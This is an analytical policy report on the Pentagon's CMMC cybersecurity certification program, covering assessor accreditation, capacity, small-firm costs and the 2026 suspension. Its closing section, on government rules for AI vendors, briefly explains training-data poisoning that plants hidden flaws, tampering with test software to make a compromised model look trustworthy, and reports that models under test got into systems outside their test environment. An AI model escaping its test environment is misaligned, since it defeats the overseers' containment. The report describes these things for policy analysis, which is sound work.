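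A firm must meet 12 requirements, according to DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations to Perform Cybersecurity* (2025). The Cyber AB checks ten of them, including insurance, financial stability, foreign ownership and qualified staff. For the other two, the department looks into the people associated with the firm and has its own assessors test the firm's network against the 110 requirements that defense contractors must meet. A firm that misses any of the 110 fails. One candidate tested in December 2022 missed 23 and had never carried out the risk assessments that it would have been checking for at other companies.

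A person first takes a course and an exam to become a certified professional, who can help on assessments under supervision. They must then take a second course and exam to become a certified assessor. Lead assessors also need five years of cybersecurity experience, five of management and three of auditing. Everyone on an assessment team must pass a government background investigation, which takes several months and has created a bottleneck, according to the Cyber AB (2026). FedRAMP does not require that investigation for 3PAO staff who assess low and moderate systems.

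Every C3PAO must sign a code of conduct that requires it to avoid actual and apparent conflicts of interest, and it can lose its authorization for violating the code. Under federal regulations, anyone who helped a contractor prepare for CMMC must wait three years before taking part in that contractor's assessment. C3PAOs may still sell advice to contractors they don't assess. A certified assessor from outside the assessment team must also review each assessment before the C3PAO submits it.

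### The inspector general's audit

DoD OIG reviewed the applications of 11 firms, chosen at random from the 48 that the Cyber AB had authorized by September 2023. The Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct on file for two of them. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing when it changed IT systems. The Cyber AB had also authorized four firms without verifying that their quality control leads, who check an assessment team's work, were certified.

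The weakest check was meant to confirm that an assessor worked at a firm. The Cyber AB asked for the person's business email address and looked at whether it matched the firm's usual format. An assessor who had left would have passed if nobody had deleted the email account. The auditors found this kind of inadequate verification for all 11 firms.

The auditors also watched the department's own assessors test three candidate firms, and concluded that two should have failed. Both had fallen short on a requirement to disable inactive accounts. The assessors had excused one because it had only two employees. The agency that runs the assessment center later agreed that this firm should have failed, but disputed the finding about the other.

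The auditors didn't examine any C3PAO's assessment of a contractor, so they had no evidence that unqualified people were passing contractors. But the email check could not have ruled this out, and nobody at the department was checking the Cyber AB's work. Officials planned to rely instead on an international standard for accreditation bodies. The Cyber AB's contract had required it to be accredited under that standard by April 2023, but it missed the deadline, which the department later moved to December 2026 at the earliest.

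The department promised to recheck every C3PAO before assessments began under the current version of CMMC. DoD OIG's status page for the audit still lists eight recommendations as open, including one for a quality assurance process and two for checking employment records.

### How many contractors need a certificate

The lowest and highest estimates of how many companies need a C3PAO's certificate both come from the Department of Defense. The program rule in the Federal Register (2024) estimates 76,598, out of a supply base of about 220,000 companies. The contracting rule in the Federal Register (2025) estimates 118,289, out of 337,968. Both estimates are about 35 percent of the total, so they differ only because they start from different numbers of companies.

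The department did not count the 337,968 companies. It took the 28,164 companies that it estimated were winning relevant contracts in recent years, assumed two bidders for each, and assumed that every bidder would bring five subcontractors:

28,164 × 2 × 6 = 337,968

This treats every bidder and subcontractor as a separate company, although one machine shop may supply several bidders. If the department had assumed three subcontractors instead of five, the total would have been about 225,000 companies, and about 79,000 would have needed certificates. GAO's count of roughly 200,000 suppliers also fits the lower estimate much better. (The figure of 80,000 in iQuasar's *Pentagon publishes final rule implementing CMMC* could be a rounding of the lower estimate, or it could be the 80,436 small companies included in the higher one.)

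About 77,000 is therefore the more credible estimate of how many companies should need a certificate, but more may seek one. *CMMC is (Not) Cancelled* (Camejo, 2026) reports that many large contractors have told all their subcontractors to get certified, whether or not they will handle CUI.

### The arithmetic

C3PAOs issued 125 new certificates in February 2026 and had capacity for 1,496, according to ISI Defense's *CMMC Bottleneck Coming* (2026). ISI Defense, which sells compliance services, based its figures on a Cyber AB town hall. The table applies both rates to both estimates of demand.

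| | 76,598 companies | 118,289 companies |
|---|---|---|
| First round at 125 a month | 51 years | 79 years |
| First round at 1,496 a month | 51 months | 79 months |
| Renewals needed each month afterward | about 2,130 | about 3,290 |

Renewals are the harder problem. A certificate lasts three years, so C3PAOs would have to reassess one thirty-sixth of all certified companies every month. Even with the lower estimate of demand, that is well above the claimed capacity. C3PAOs could keep about 54,000 companies certified at 1,496 assessments a month, and 4,500 at February's pace.

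Even 2,130 is a minimum. According to the Cyber AB, a contractor that makes a significant change to its certified network has to pay for another complete assessment. The Cyber AB wants the department to allow smaller reviews that cover only the change.

A contractor needs a certificate only when it competes for a contract that requires one, and the 2024 rule spread the first assessments over seven years. But the phasing left most of the work until late. In the 2025 rule, the department expected CMMC at all levels to affect 18,554 small companies in the third year and 229,818 in the fourth. Camejo says that preparing for an assessment and getting one takes longer than bidding, so contractors can't safely wait for the right contract to appear.

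### Too few assessors or too few ready contractors

ISI Defense's figures imply that C3PAOs used 8 percent of their capacity in February, and the company says average use has been below 10 percent since the program began. It attributes this mainly to contractors not being ready to be assessed. That explanation fits contractors' low self-reported scores and MITRE's expectation that very few would pass on the first attempt.

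However, ISI Defense doesn't explain where the figure of 1,496 comes from, and it looks too high. Each assessment requires a team of at least two assessors and a third to review the work. The government's test of the candidate firm that missed 23 requirements took five days. If that is typical, 1,496 assessments would take 14,960 person-days for the teams alone. There were probably about 750 certified assessors by February, so each would have had to spend about 20 days on assessments that month. That is every working day, with no time left for preparing, writing reports or reviewing colleagues' work. Real capacity might have been half as large, but even then C3PAOs would have been using only about a sixth of it.

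Others in the industry describe a shortage. CyberSheath's *Why Defense Contractors Face a C3PAO Capacity Crisis*, apparently written in late 2025, says C3PAOs were booking assessments six to nine months ahead. In July 2026 Camejo, a consultant who helps contractors prepare, reported months-long backlogs and said C3PAOs could "name their own price". Consultants have an interest in both stories, since contractors who fear a long wait or a failed assessment are more likely to hire them.

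Both accounts can be true. A contractor that expects to be ready in eight months may reserve a date now, which fills the calendar without producing certificates. CyberSheath also says that some contractors pay for an assessment before they are compliant, then have to fix their systems and pay again. These contractors take up two slots to get one certificate. Assessors who are helping unready contractors are also not available to certify anyone.

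The Cyber AB's own figures, from an August 2026 letter to the department, suggest supply was growing quickly. The Cyber AB counted over 110 C3PAOs and over 1,100 certified assessors, about three-quarters more assessors than GAO had counted eight months earlier. C3PAOs had issued about 2,000 certificates since early 2025, roughly 100 a month. The Cyber AB said there would be enough assessors by the end of 2028, when the department had planned to finish introducing CMMC.

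It gave no calculation, but the claim is plausible if about 77,000 companies need certificates. If each assessment takes two people five days, and assessors spend half their time on assessments, handling 2,130 a month would take about 2,130 assessors. If the number of assessors had kept growing by about 58 a month, as it did between December and August, it would have reached that level in early 2028. With 118,289 companies, there would not have been enough assessors until the second half of 2029. Both dates are optimistic, because large contractors take longer to assess and some certified assessors may rarely do the work.

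They also assume that people would keep joining the profession. Many assessors trained because they expected the November 2026 deadline to bring them customers, but the department suspended it in July. The Cyber AB warned that the industry would "not be able to endure another extensive hiatus" unless existing certificates kept their value and assessments continued.

Unready contractors probably limited the number of certificates in early 2026 more than a lack of assessors did. If most of those contractors had become ready by the deadline, the number of assessors would have become the limit. The time a fully prepared contractor waits for an assessment and the number of assessments that end in failure or withdrawal would be more useful figures, but the published counts include neither.

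GAO found that the department had no documented plan for what to do if private assessors couldn't meet demand. Officials said they hadn't assessed such risks because they were outside the department's control. GAO replied that this was the reason to plan for them, and the department agreed to do so. The department did control some of the supply. In December 2025, 14 firms were waiting for its own assessors to test them, and another 14 had passed but were waiting for the Cyber AB to authorize them.

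### How a deadline and a shortage affect rigor

The clearest effect is pressure to waive the requirement. In January 2025 the department gave senior acquisition officials the power to waive CMMC assessments, and officials told GAO that they would use waivers to manage a shortage. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose of verifying security. CSIS thinks the third-party phase might have required many waivers to avoid disrupting purchases. That is a reasonable inference, but the department suspended the phase before anyone could test it.

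Demand for lenient assessors is also an inference. A contractor that will lose its main customer without a certificate by November has an obvious reason to look for an easy assessor, and it is free to choose one. But a shortage gives C3PAOs less reason to be lenient, because a firm with a nine-month waiting list can more easily afford to lose a client who dislikes its findings than a firm with few bookings can. The larger danger in a real shortage is that assessors rush. If ISI Defense is right that assessors were mostly idle, the pressure to be lenient may have been greater in early 2026 than it would have been with a long line of applicants.

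Assessors can be more lenient or stricter without breaking a rule. An assessor at a company with 500 laptops will examine only a sample, and the assessor or the C3PAO often chooses that sample. *The Need for Standardized Evidence Sampling in CMMC Assessments* (2026), a survey of assessors, found that their choices varied even when they were given identical scenarios. A contractor could therefore look for a C3PAO that tends to check less, though there is no direct evidence that contractors do this.

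The third pressure is demand for advice. ISI Defense says that contractors' lack of readiness pushes assessors into advisory work and mock assessments, which are practice runs before the official one. The Cyber AB bought a mock assessment before the government tested its network, and found it "extremely helpful". The demand is real, but the only evidence that it draws assessors away from certification is one vendor's statement. Advice seems likely to pay better, but this is an inference from how long the work takes. A contractor that is far from ready may need months of help, while an assessment can be over in a week.

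The three-year rule stops a C3PAO from assessing contractors it recently advised, but it may not stop two C3PAOs from trading referrals. Each could advise its own clients and send them to the other for assessment, which would give both a reason to be lenient. No public evidence shows that this has happened. An accreditation body could look for it by checking whether contractors advised by one firm keep going to the same assessor and passing at unusually high rates.

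In its August letter, the Cyber AB also asked the department to lower the minimum number of certified assessors on each assessment from three to two, and to consider replacing the government background investigation with a commercial one. It said both changes would lower contractors' costs and the second would also bring in more assessors. A lead assessor and a reviewer may well be enough for a contractor with a small, well-documented network. But the lead would work without the third assessor, who is well placed to notice if the lead is being too lenient with a client.

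## Costs for small contractors and the suspension of CMMC's third-party phase

The Department of Defense suspended CMMC's third-party phase four months before it was due to begin, mainly because of what officials said it would cost small companies. Estimates of that cost range from about $31,000 to almost $600,000 because they cover different things.

### What a small firm pays for

The department estimated that a small company would pay a third-party assessor (C3PAO) roughly $31,000 for an initial Level 2 assessment, as CSIS reports. With the company's own preparation, paperwork and staff time, the total would be about $102,000. The department cautioned in its 2024 Federal Register rule that these were averages and that it had not used actual C3PAO prices, which the market would set.

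Neither number includes the cost of meeting the 110 requirements, because contractors holding CUI should already have met them. A firm that hasn't may have to buy login tools and encryption, build a separate network for CUI, and pay every year for licenses, monitoring and staff.

The Cyber AB, the accreditation body, had to meet the same requirements itself. In its August response to the department, it listed its main expenses as an outside company to run and guard its network, licenses for Microsoft's GCC High, and a practice assessment (Cyber AB, 2026). The amounts are blacked out in the public version, but the Cyber AB called GCC High "extremely expensive". So contractors buy GCC High, among other things, to show that they are secure, even though FedRAMP approved it without being able to assess it.

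The Small Business Administration (SBA, 2026) estimated that total compliance costs, including the cost of meeting the standard, can reach about $593,800 for a small firm that needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 for one that can assess itself. *Rulemaking by Memo* (McLaughlin and Rishikof, 2026) treats the lower figure as the cost of the safeguards, which contractors must have in place whether or not an outsider checks them. That is roughly right, although the figure presumably also covers the self-assessment. On this reading, the suspension saves a small firm about $205,200, or about a third of the total.

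| Part of the cost | Estimate | Effect of the suspension |
|---|---|---|
| C3PAO's fee | About $31,000 | Removed for now |
| The firm's preparation, documents and staff time | About $71,000 | Reduced, since a self-assessment takes some of the same work |
| Meeting the 110 requirements | Up to about $388,600, including a self-assessment | None |

SBA's figure of $205,200 for the outside assessment is twice the department's estimate, and SBA announced its totals without a breakdown. C3PAOs may charge more than the department assumed, or the firms that need them may have more complicated networks. The SBA Office of Advocacy had already told the department in 2025 that it was underestimating the cost of certification.

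The relevant cost figure depends on the decision. A shop owner deciding whether to stay in defense work has to compare the full cost with the profit from that work. An official deciding whether to require outside assessors should count only the cost the assessors add. This distinction is harder to apply to firms that have ignored the requirements since 2017, because an outside assessment would in practice have forced them to spend the full amount. The suspension saves them that amount only if they keep breaking their contracts.

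### Why the cost falls unevenly

Many of these costs barely change with the amount of defense work a company does. Suppose a machine shop sells $4 million of parts a year, a tenth of it to defense customers. A certificate lasts three years, so the department's estimate of $102,000 comes to $34,000 a year, or 8.5 percent of the shop's defense sales. SBA's total, if it covers the same three years, comes to almost half of those sales. A shop of the same size that sold only to defense customers would pay less than 1 percent by the department's estimate and about 5 percent by SBA's. The burden is therefore heaviest on companies that do only a little defense work, which are the suppliers the department says it most wants to attract.

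The department knew this when it wrote the rule and refused to make an exception. It reasoned that a single sensitive document needs the same protection as many, and that stolen information does the same damage whatever the size of the company that lost it. It wrote that a small business that can't meet the standard "should not receive CUI". This is sound as security policy, but it assumes that only companies that need CUI will have to meet the standard.

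Prime contractors (the companies that hold the main contract with the government) have pushed Level 2 onto subcontractors whose current work doesn't involve CUI. CSIS compares this to buying insurance. A prime that may need to share a sensitive drawing next year avoids a problem by demanding the certificate now, and the subcontractor pays for it. The department had expected most small businesses to need only Level 1, but it declined to interfere, writing in the 2024 rule that it "cannot dictate business practices" between primes and their subcontractors.

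The government adds to the problem by marking CUI inconsistently. A shop that receives an unmarked drawing of a bracket has to guess whether it is CUI. If the shop guesses yes, every computer that stores the drawing and every employee who opens it may fall inside the assessment. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) quotes a post in which the chief information officer's office acknowledged that the department's "inconsistent" marking had created friction for suppliers. Marking CUI consistently is also one of the few ways the department could reduce costs without weakening any safeguard.

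Finally, small firms have to pay for compliance up front. A contractor whose contract reimburses its costs may be able to charge some of its security spending to the government, but one with a fixed-price contract has to build the expense into its next bid. A Defense Department official quoted in Federal News Network's *DoD shepherds CMMC through Trump deregulatory initiative* (2025) expected contractors to "pass it on to the government" and was warning program managers to budget for it. But a company recovers the money only if it wins the contract. A newcomer must finance the network, training and assessment before it can compete for its first contract, while an established supplier may already have all three.

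No one knows how many firms would leave because of this. *The real reason CMMC costs are shocking companies* (2026), an opinion article in Washington Technology, cited a projection by unnamed industry analysts that 15 to 20 percent of defense suppliers, or 33,000 to 44,000 companies, might quit. SBA said that many had left or were considering it, but gave no count.

The Cyber AB argues that small companies can meet the standard. It points out that about 80 percent of C3PAOs are small businesses, and that they had to pass a government test against the same 110 requirements without being able to bill the department for the expense. This shows that being small doesn't by itself keep a company from passing, but C3PAOs are computer services companies that sell expertise in this very standard, and some candidates still failed. A shop with 20 machinists and one part-time IT contractor would find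 it much harder.

### What the department stopped

On July 13, 2026, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, and its under secretary for acquisition, Michael Duffey, suspended the third-party phase through two memoranda. *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, 2026) explains that one set up a CMMC Reform Task Force and the other gave instructions to contracting officers for handling current solicitations and contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC suspension caught industry off guard, but the reasons did not* (2026) reported that the timing surprised contractors, although they had complained about the costs for years.

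Officials gave several reasons for the pause. Davies wrote that the program was "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defense industry rapidly (Ramish and Prince, 2026, *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks*). She also cited SBA's findings on cost and said there were too few assessors to meet the November deadline, according to the official announcement (Lopez, 2026, *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*). Duffey said the pause would keep the rules from forcing companies out of the market. Davies's office gave assessors further reasons, including undefined CUI, outdated standards and too much focus on compliance, according to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*.

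These problems call for different solutions. A shortage of assessors is a reason to delay the deadline, and expensive assessments are a reason to subsidize them or require fewer. But suspending third-party assessments doesn't fix the government's failure to define CUI, or the outdated standard, which companies still use when they assess themselves.

Beyond the delay, the instructions required contracting officers to remove C3PAO and Level 3 requirements from open solicitations "as soon as practicable", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026). Officers also had to remove these requirements from existing contracts at the next option or scheduled administrative change. The chief information officer's memorandum barred waivers of CMMC requirements during the review.

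Contractors must still meet SP 800-171 and report their own scores, and they are liable for false ones. The government still inspects a few selected contractors. Prime contractors can also keep asking subcontractors for certificates, because the memoranda concern the government's own contracts.

That may help explain why many firms carried on. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a survey conducted after the pause by Redspin, a company that sells CMMC assessments. Most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working toward it, and security budgets had barely changed. Companies that answer an assessor's survey are probably more committed to CMMC than most contractors.

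The suspension also penalized companies that had prepared early. By August, about 2,000 contractors had paid for a certificate that the department then stopped requiring, while companies that ignored the deadline paid nothing. CMMC had already been through what the Cyber AB calls a "protracted three-year" pause while the department rewrote its rules. Suppliers facing the next federal certification deadline, for CMMC or for AI models, have good reason to wait and see whether officials will keep it.

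### What contractors told the task force

The task force first met on July 16, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force to review CMMC hits the ground running* (2026), and had 60 days for its review. It asked companies seven questions, which the SBA Office of Advocacy reproduced. The questions covered the biggest costs, which safeguards reduced risk the most and the least, how companies used commercial security products, the difficulties of self-assessment, and which reforms would "drastically reduce costs" or improve resilience. The task force did not ask what outside assessments had found or whether they were worth the money, so the answers were likely to be much more informative about costs than about benefits.

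In September Davies said the department had received more than 1,100 responses, totaling over 10,000 pages, and that people rather than AI were reading them. More than 3,000 people had attended meetings around the country. She said more than half of the respondents favored "putting this on hold and seeking some level of reform". That figure combines support for a pause with support for reform, which don't always go together. The Cyber AB, for example, told the department that it supported reform but wanted assessments to continue.

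Federal News Network's October 26 investigation, summarized in Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, later provided more detail. It drew on internal department summaries of 997 responses, 509 of them from the defense industry. The difference between 997 and 1,100 has no public explanation. More importantly, only about half of the summarized responses came from the defense industry, so Davies's majority could look quite different among defense firms alone.

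Respondents frequently complained about software licenses, specialized systems, documentation, and uncertainty over which information they had to protect. Some also named the cost of third-party assessments. Federal News Network's headline described the department's reasons for the pause as "falling apart", which is too strong, since the responses do support the claim that compliance is expensive. They give much less support to pausing third-party assessments, because companies must pay for most of what they complained about with or without an outside assessor.

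Universities, which do much of the department's research, had similar complaints. EDUCAUSE, a higher education technology association, asked for more flexible requirements and better access to the department's compliance experts (Cummings, 2026, *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review*).

Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that the task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps. According to Hive Systems, the simpler steps were more consistent guidance for assessors, better marking of CUI, and clearer explanations of which systems need protection. The slower steps included giving credit for work done under other security standards, changing the deadlines for fixing gaps, and moving to a newer revision of SP 800-171. The task force also discussed restarting the third-party phase in a narrower form.

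These were only options. The 60 days ended on September 11. In late August Davies had declined to give a new date for the report but said this would not be a six- to twelve-month study, according to Secureframe (2026), a compliance software company. Third-party assessments were supposed to become mandatory on November 10 but did not. By early December 2026 the department had not announced whether it would restart, replace or abolish them.

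### Is compliance security?

"Compliance doesn't equal security," Davies said in September, because an assessment shows only how secure a company is on the day it is assessed. She wants continuous checks that keep up with attackers. She also pointed out that CMMC protects data but doesn't cover how to keep a production line running. A factory could protect every sensitive drawing and still have to stop work because an intruder had disabled the computers that control its machines.

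Both criticisms are fair, but neither supports going back to self-assessment. Like a C3PAO assessment, a self-assessment covers a single point in time, but no independent party conducts it. FedRAMP 20x shows what continuous checking might look like and how much engineering it takes, even for companies that build cloud software. A parts maker with old machine controllers would need a simpler version, which CMMC does not yet have.

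The Cyber AB argues that the department has only three ways to check a contractor: trust the company, send a government inspector, or rely on a private assessor. It says that self-assessment has failed and that the government can't build a large enough inspection force. It has a financial interest in the third option, since it collects fees from C3PAOs. But its best evidence is its admission to the department that its own self-assessments "lacked the necessary rigor and attention to detail" that later outside checks provided. It blamed a conflict of interest that exists in any company, because IT staff who report a gap to their bosses may seem to be admitting to poor work.

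The organization that oversees CMMC's assessors thus failed to assess itself well, despite having strong reason to, and a small manufacturer is unlikely to do better.

The Cyber AB also agreed with much of the department's complaint about paperwork. It said assessment preparation had required documents and wording out of proportion to their security value, even for safeguards that an assessor could verify directly. In its experience, the greatest benefits came from multifactor login, limits on what each user can access, log monitoring, and prompt software updates. A reform that kept outside checks on these safeguards and cut the narrative documents would address both sides' strongest points.

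Katie Arrington, a former chief information officer of the department, also argued in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (2026) that this was the wrong moment to loosen the standard. The department has not formally loosened it, because the 110 requirements still apply, but it has given up most of its ability to find out which contractors meet them.

### Can a memorandum suspend a rule?

CMMC rests on two regulations that the department adopted after publishing drafts and considering public comments. McLaughlin and Rishikof argue that the department can't suspend the regulations' main provision with a memorandum. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules, an agency can quickly change its interpretation of a regulation, but it normally has to go through public comment again to change the regulation's binding obligations.

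The department's best answer is that the regulation already introduces CMMC in phases and lets contracting offices choose the level for each purchase, so postponing a phase could be an ordinary use of that discretion. McLaughlin and Rishikof concede that this argument has force on timing. It is weaker as a defense of the order to remove requirements from existing contracts, because that changes a current obligation and not just the date of a future one.

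They consider the ban on waivers the clearest defect, because the regulation lets officials grant waivers case by case. This may be the easiest defect to prove, but it seems to matter least in practice. A waiver is most useful to a company that can't get an outside assessment in time, and no company has to get an outside assessment during the suspension.

McLaughlin and Rishikof also argue that the department did not adequately explain its reversal. Courts expect an agency that reverses itself to acknowledge the change, give reasons, and consider the people who relied on the old policy. Assessors and contractors had spent heavily because they were relying on the November date. McLaughlin and Rishikof say the department did not weigh those investments in the memoranda, which discuss burden and red tape but do not mention espionage, China or Russia. The department needed at least to explain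 why relying on self-reported scores was now acceptable.

McLaughlin and Rishikof also dispute the claim that there were too few assessors, but they cite spare capacity from before most contractors would have had to apply to meet the deadline.

Even a successful lawsuit might change little. A court could limit relief to the companies that sued, and the department could adopt the same policy again after taking public comments. No court had ruled on the suspension when McLaughlin and Rishikof published in September. Their argument is strongest as a criticism of how the department acted, and it doesn't settle whether a properly explained suspension would have been good policy.

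### Remedies for small firms

CSIS considers loans and grants the clearest remedy. The SBA could offer ten-year loans for the one-time costs of compliance, which firms would repay through contract prices or have forgiven for good performance. Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already have grant programs that cover CMMC expenses. Loans suit equipment and network upgrades better than assessments, because a firm that borrowed for its first certificate would need to renew it three times before paying off the loan. A newcomer that takes out a loan also bears the risk of never winning a contract.

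A grant would remove that risk. The department's 2025 rule classed 68 percent of the companies needing a C3PAO as small. If the same share holds for the more credible total of about 77,000 companies, about 52,000 are small. Paying the $31,000 fee for each of them would cost about $1.6 billion every three years, or roughly $540 million a year. Covering the whole $102,000 would cost about $1.8 billion a year. The government would probably pay part of this anyway through higher contract prices, but a grant would reach firms before they bid. A grant could also let the government choose the assessor.

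Narrowing the scope would be cheaper, because a firm that never receives CUI needs no Level 2 certificate. The department could mark CUI properly and discourage primes from demanding Level 2 when Level 1 is enough. Guidance alone may not change much, because primes will keep asking for more than they need as long as it costs them nothing. Requiring a prime to name the CUI it expects to share, or to pay for the certificate, would give it a reason to be selective.

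A company that does need CUI can keep it in an enclave, a small separate network, so the rest of its computers stay outside the assessment. The Cyber AB did this itself. An enclave works well for an engineering office that only reads and edits documents, but it is harder to use in a machine shop, where a drawing has to become instructions for a machine on the factory floor.

Several firms can also share a system run by an outside provider. McLaughlin and Rishikof credit certified managed service providers, which operate computer networks for other companies, with much of the growth in Level 2 certificates. Under the 2024 rule, a provider that isn't a cloud service can volunteer for its own C3PAO assessment. One team of specialists can maintain the same safeguards for many small clients, which can reduce the largest part of the cost and not just the assessor's fee. Clients remain responsible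 for their own staff, buildings and machines. The arrangement also carries FedRAMP's main risk, because a mistake in assessing the provider would affect every client. Commenters suggested that the department share CUI only through its own secure platforms, which would have spared some small firms from storing CUI at all, but the department rejected the idea.

Giving credit for other certificates would help companies that already pay for commercial audits. The Cyber AB suggested that the department accept some cloud services based on ISO 27001, an international security standard, or a SOC 2 Type II report, instead of requiring FedRAMP authorization or its equivalent. The savings depend on how much the audits overlap. A SOC 2 report on a company's payroll system is no evidence about the server that holds its weapon drawings, so somebody still has to compare what each audit covered. The client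 usually chooses and pays these auditors too, so extra certificates can reduce duplicated work but don't make the evidence more independent.

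## Government requirements and agreements for AI vendors

AI companies that sell to the government also face requirements and agreements specific to AI. Few of these involve anything like a certificate.

| | What the government wants | Who checks | Who pays for the check | What follows from failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1513 of the 2026 defense act | Protection of AI models against theft and tampering | For the Department of Defense to decide | For the department to decide | Depends on future contract rules |
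| Commerce Department testing agreements | A chance to test models before and after release | Government testers | The government | No formal penalty |
| Executive order of June 2, 2026 | Early access to models with strong cyber abilities | The National Security Agency | The government | No formal penalty |
| White House Accord | Internal safety controls that work | An auditor each company hires | The company | No formal penalty |
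| Energy Department AI clause | Accurate and ideologically neutral answers | Contracting officers | No outside check to pay for | Possible loss of the contract |
| Defense Department "any lawful use" term | No vendor limits on lawful uses | The department | No outside check to pay for | Exclusion, in the one case so far |

### Security for the model itself

FedRAMP and CMMC protect the government's information. United States Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), enacted that December, is meant to protect AI models as well. It requires the secretary of defense to write a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems the Department of Defense acquires. The framework must cover a system's source code, its weights, the data and methods used to develop it, and the software that tests whether it is trustworthy, which an intruder could alter to make a compromised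 model appear trustworthy.

Congress named several threats, including disloyal insiders, counterfeit parts, theft, accidental exposure and data poisoning, in which an attacker slips material into the training data so that the model learns a hidden flaw. The most capable systems must get protection similar to that of national security systems, the computers the government uses for work such as intelligence and military command.

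The requirements will bind any company that contracts with the department to develop, deploy, store or host such a system. It is less clear which systems count as "acquired" by the department. If paying for access to a model on the vendor's servers counts, the rules could cover the weights of a commercial product that millions of other people use. Otherwise, they would not cover the way most employees use a chatbot. Congress included companies that host models, which suggests it intended the broader reading.

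Like FedRAMP and CMMC, Section 1513 does not address how a model behaves, so a developer could guard its weights perfectly and still sell a model that gives dangerous advice. Another provision of the same act gives the department until June 2027 to produce a framework for assessing AI models, which is a more natural place for tests of behavior. The department will be buying and using models while that framework is being developed.

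Congress told the department to build the security framework "to the maximum extent feasible" as an extension of existing programs, including CMMC, and to write the requirements into its contracting rules. It set no deadline for either step, according to *CMMC for AI?* (2026), an alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The only fixed date was June 16, 2026, when the department had to give the congressional defense committees a status update. The act doesn't require the department to publish the update, so outsiders may not learn how far the work has progressed. CMMC took almost six years to go from a similar provision to its first contracts. At that pace, the AI requirements would reach contracts in late 2031.

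A month after the update was due, the department suspended CMMC's third-party phase. Section 1513 is still law, and the department can still extend CMMC's 110 requirements, scores and yearly affirmations. But the suspended phase would have supplied the independent evidence, and Section 1513 does not require an outside assessor. The department could satisfy the law by having AI developers score themselves, as MORSE did.

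Defense Department officials said there were too few assessors for tens of thousands of contractors. That excuse is weaker for AI vendors than for machine shops, because only a handful of companies develop frontier models and the department's own assessment center could visit every one. Skill is a harder problem, since CMMC assessors know how to check login rules and log files, but finding poisoned training data takes different expertise.

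Congress also gave the department a reason to ask for less by requiring it to weigh the benefits of each security requirement against how much it would slow AI development. Officials made a similar argument about expanding the defense industry when they suspended CMMC's third-party phase.

### Government testing before release

The Commerce Department already tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of NIST. *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes this work. Since 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements that let CAISI, and its predecessor before it, test their models before and after release. On May 5, 2026, the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, and that it had renegotiated the two original agreements to match the administration's AI policy. CAISI reported that it had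 done more than 40 assessments by then, some of them on unreleased models.

These agreements avoid the payment problem in FedRAMP and CMMC because the developer neither picks nor pays the tester. But the agreements are voluntary, so the developer still controls access. A tester who presses too hard risks losing access to the next model, much as a 3PAO risks losing the next contract.

About a week after President Trump signed an executive order on AI on June 2, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to Tillipman. The testing continued, and agencies may still benefit from it because CAISI agreed in March to support evaluations for USAi, a platform where agencies try out AI tools.

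Under the June order, developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Officials were to write a classified set of tests by August 1, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models" because of their cyber abilities. The label warns that a model is powerful and doesn't mean it failed anything. Trump included a statement that nothing in the voluntary framework authorizes a license requirement for new models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google called the order an important step (Fortune, 2026).

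Tillipman accepts that the test questions have to be secret, because developers would otherwise train their models to pass. She objects to keeping the threshold secret too, because a company may lose business over a label without knowing why it received it, and the order creates no right to challenge the decision in court.

A secret standard also makes the tester's mistakes harder to find. ProPublica could show that FedRAMP had approved GCC High without adequate data-flow diagrams partly because FedRAMP had published what a diagram should contain. If the NSA misjudged a model, or softened its judgment because agencies already depended on the product, a reporter would have no published standard to compare the decision with.

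### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing the government has to an auditing scheme for AI developers. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Trump signed the accord on September 29, 2026, with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed cases in which models under test got into systems outside the test environment. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although agencies get many of their AI models through those companies' clouds.

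The document is two pages long, and one of them holds signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A news agency report, Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), reproduces most of the text. It sets out four layers of "controls and audits" that each company should have:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
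- An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An "independent external auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal team and the auditors.

The signatories added that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law eventually. Trump called the agreement morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summarized the terms similarly in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

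The Accord set no dates. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, started work in October by telling companies to report incidents. On December 3 the task force met the companies and agreed on deadlines. The White House named the same companies that had signed the Accord, except that it listed SpaceX instead of xAI, for which Elon Musk had signed.

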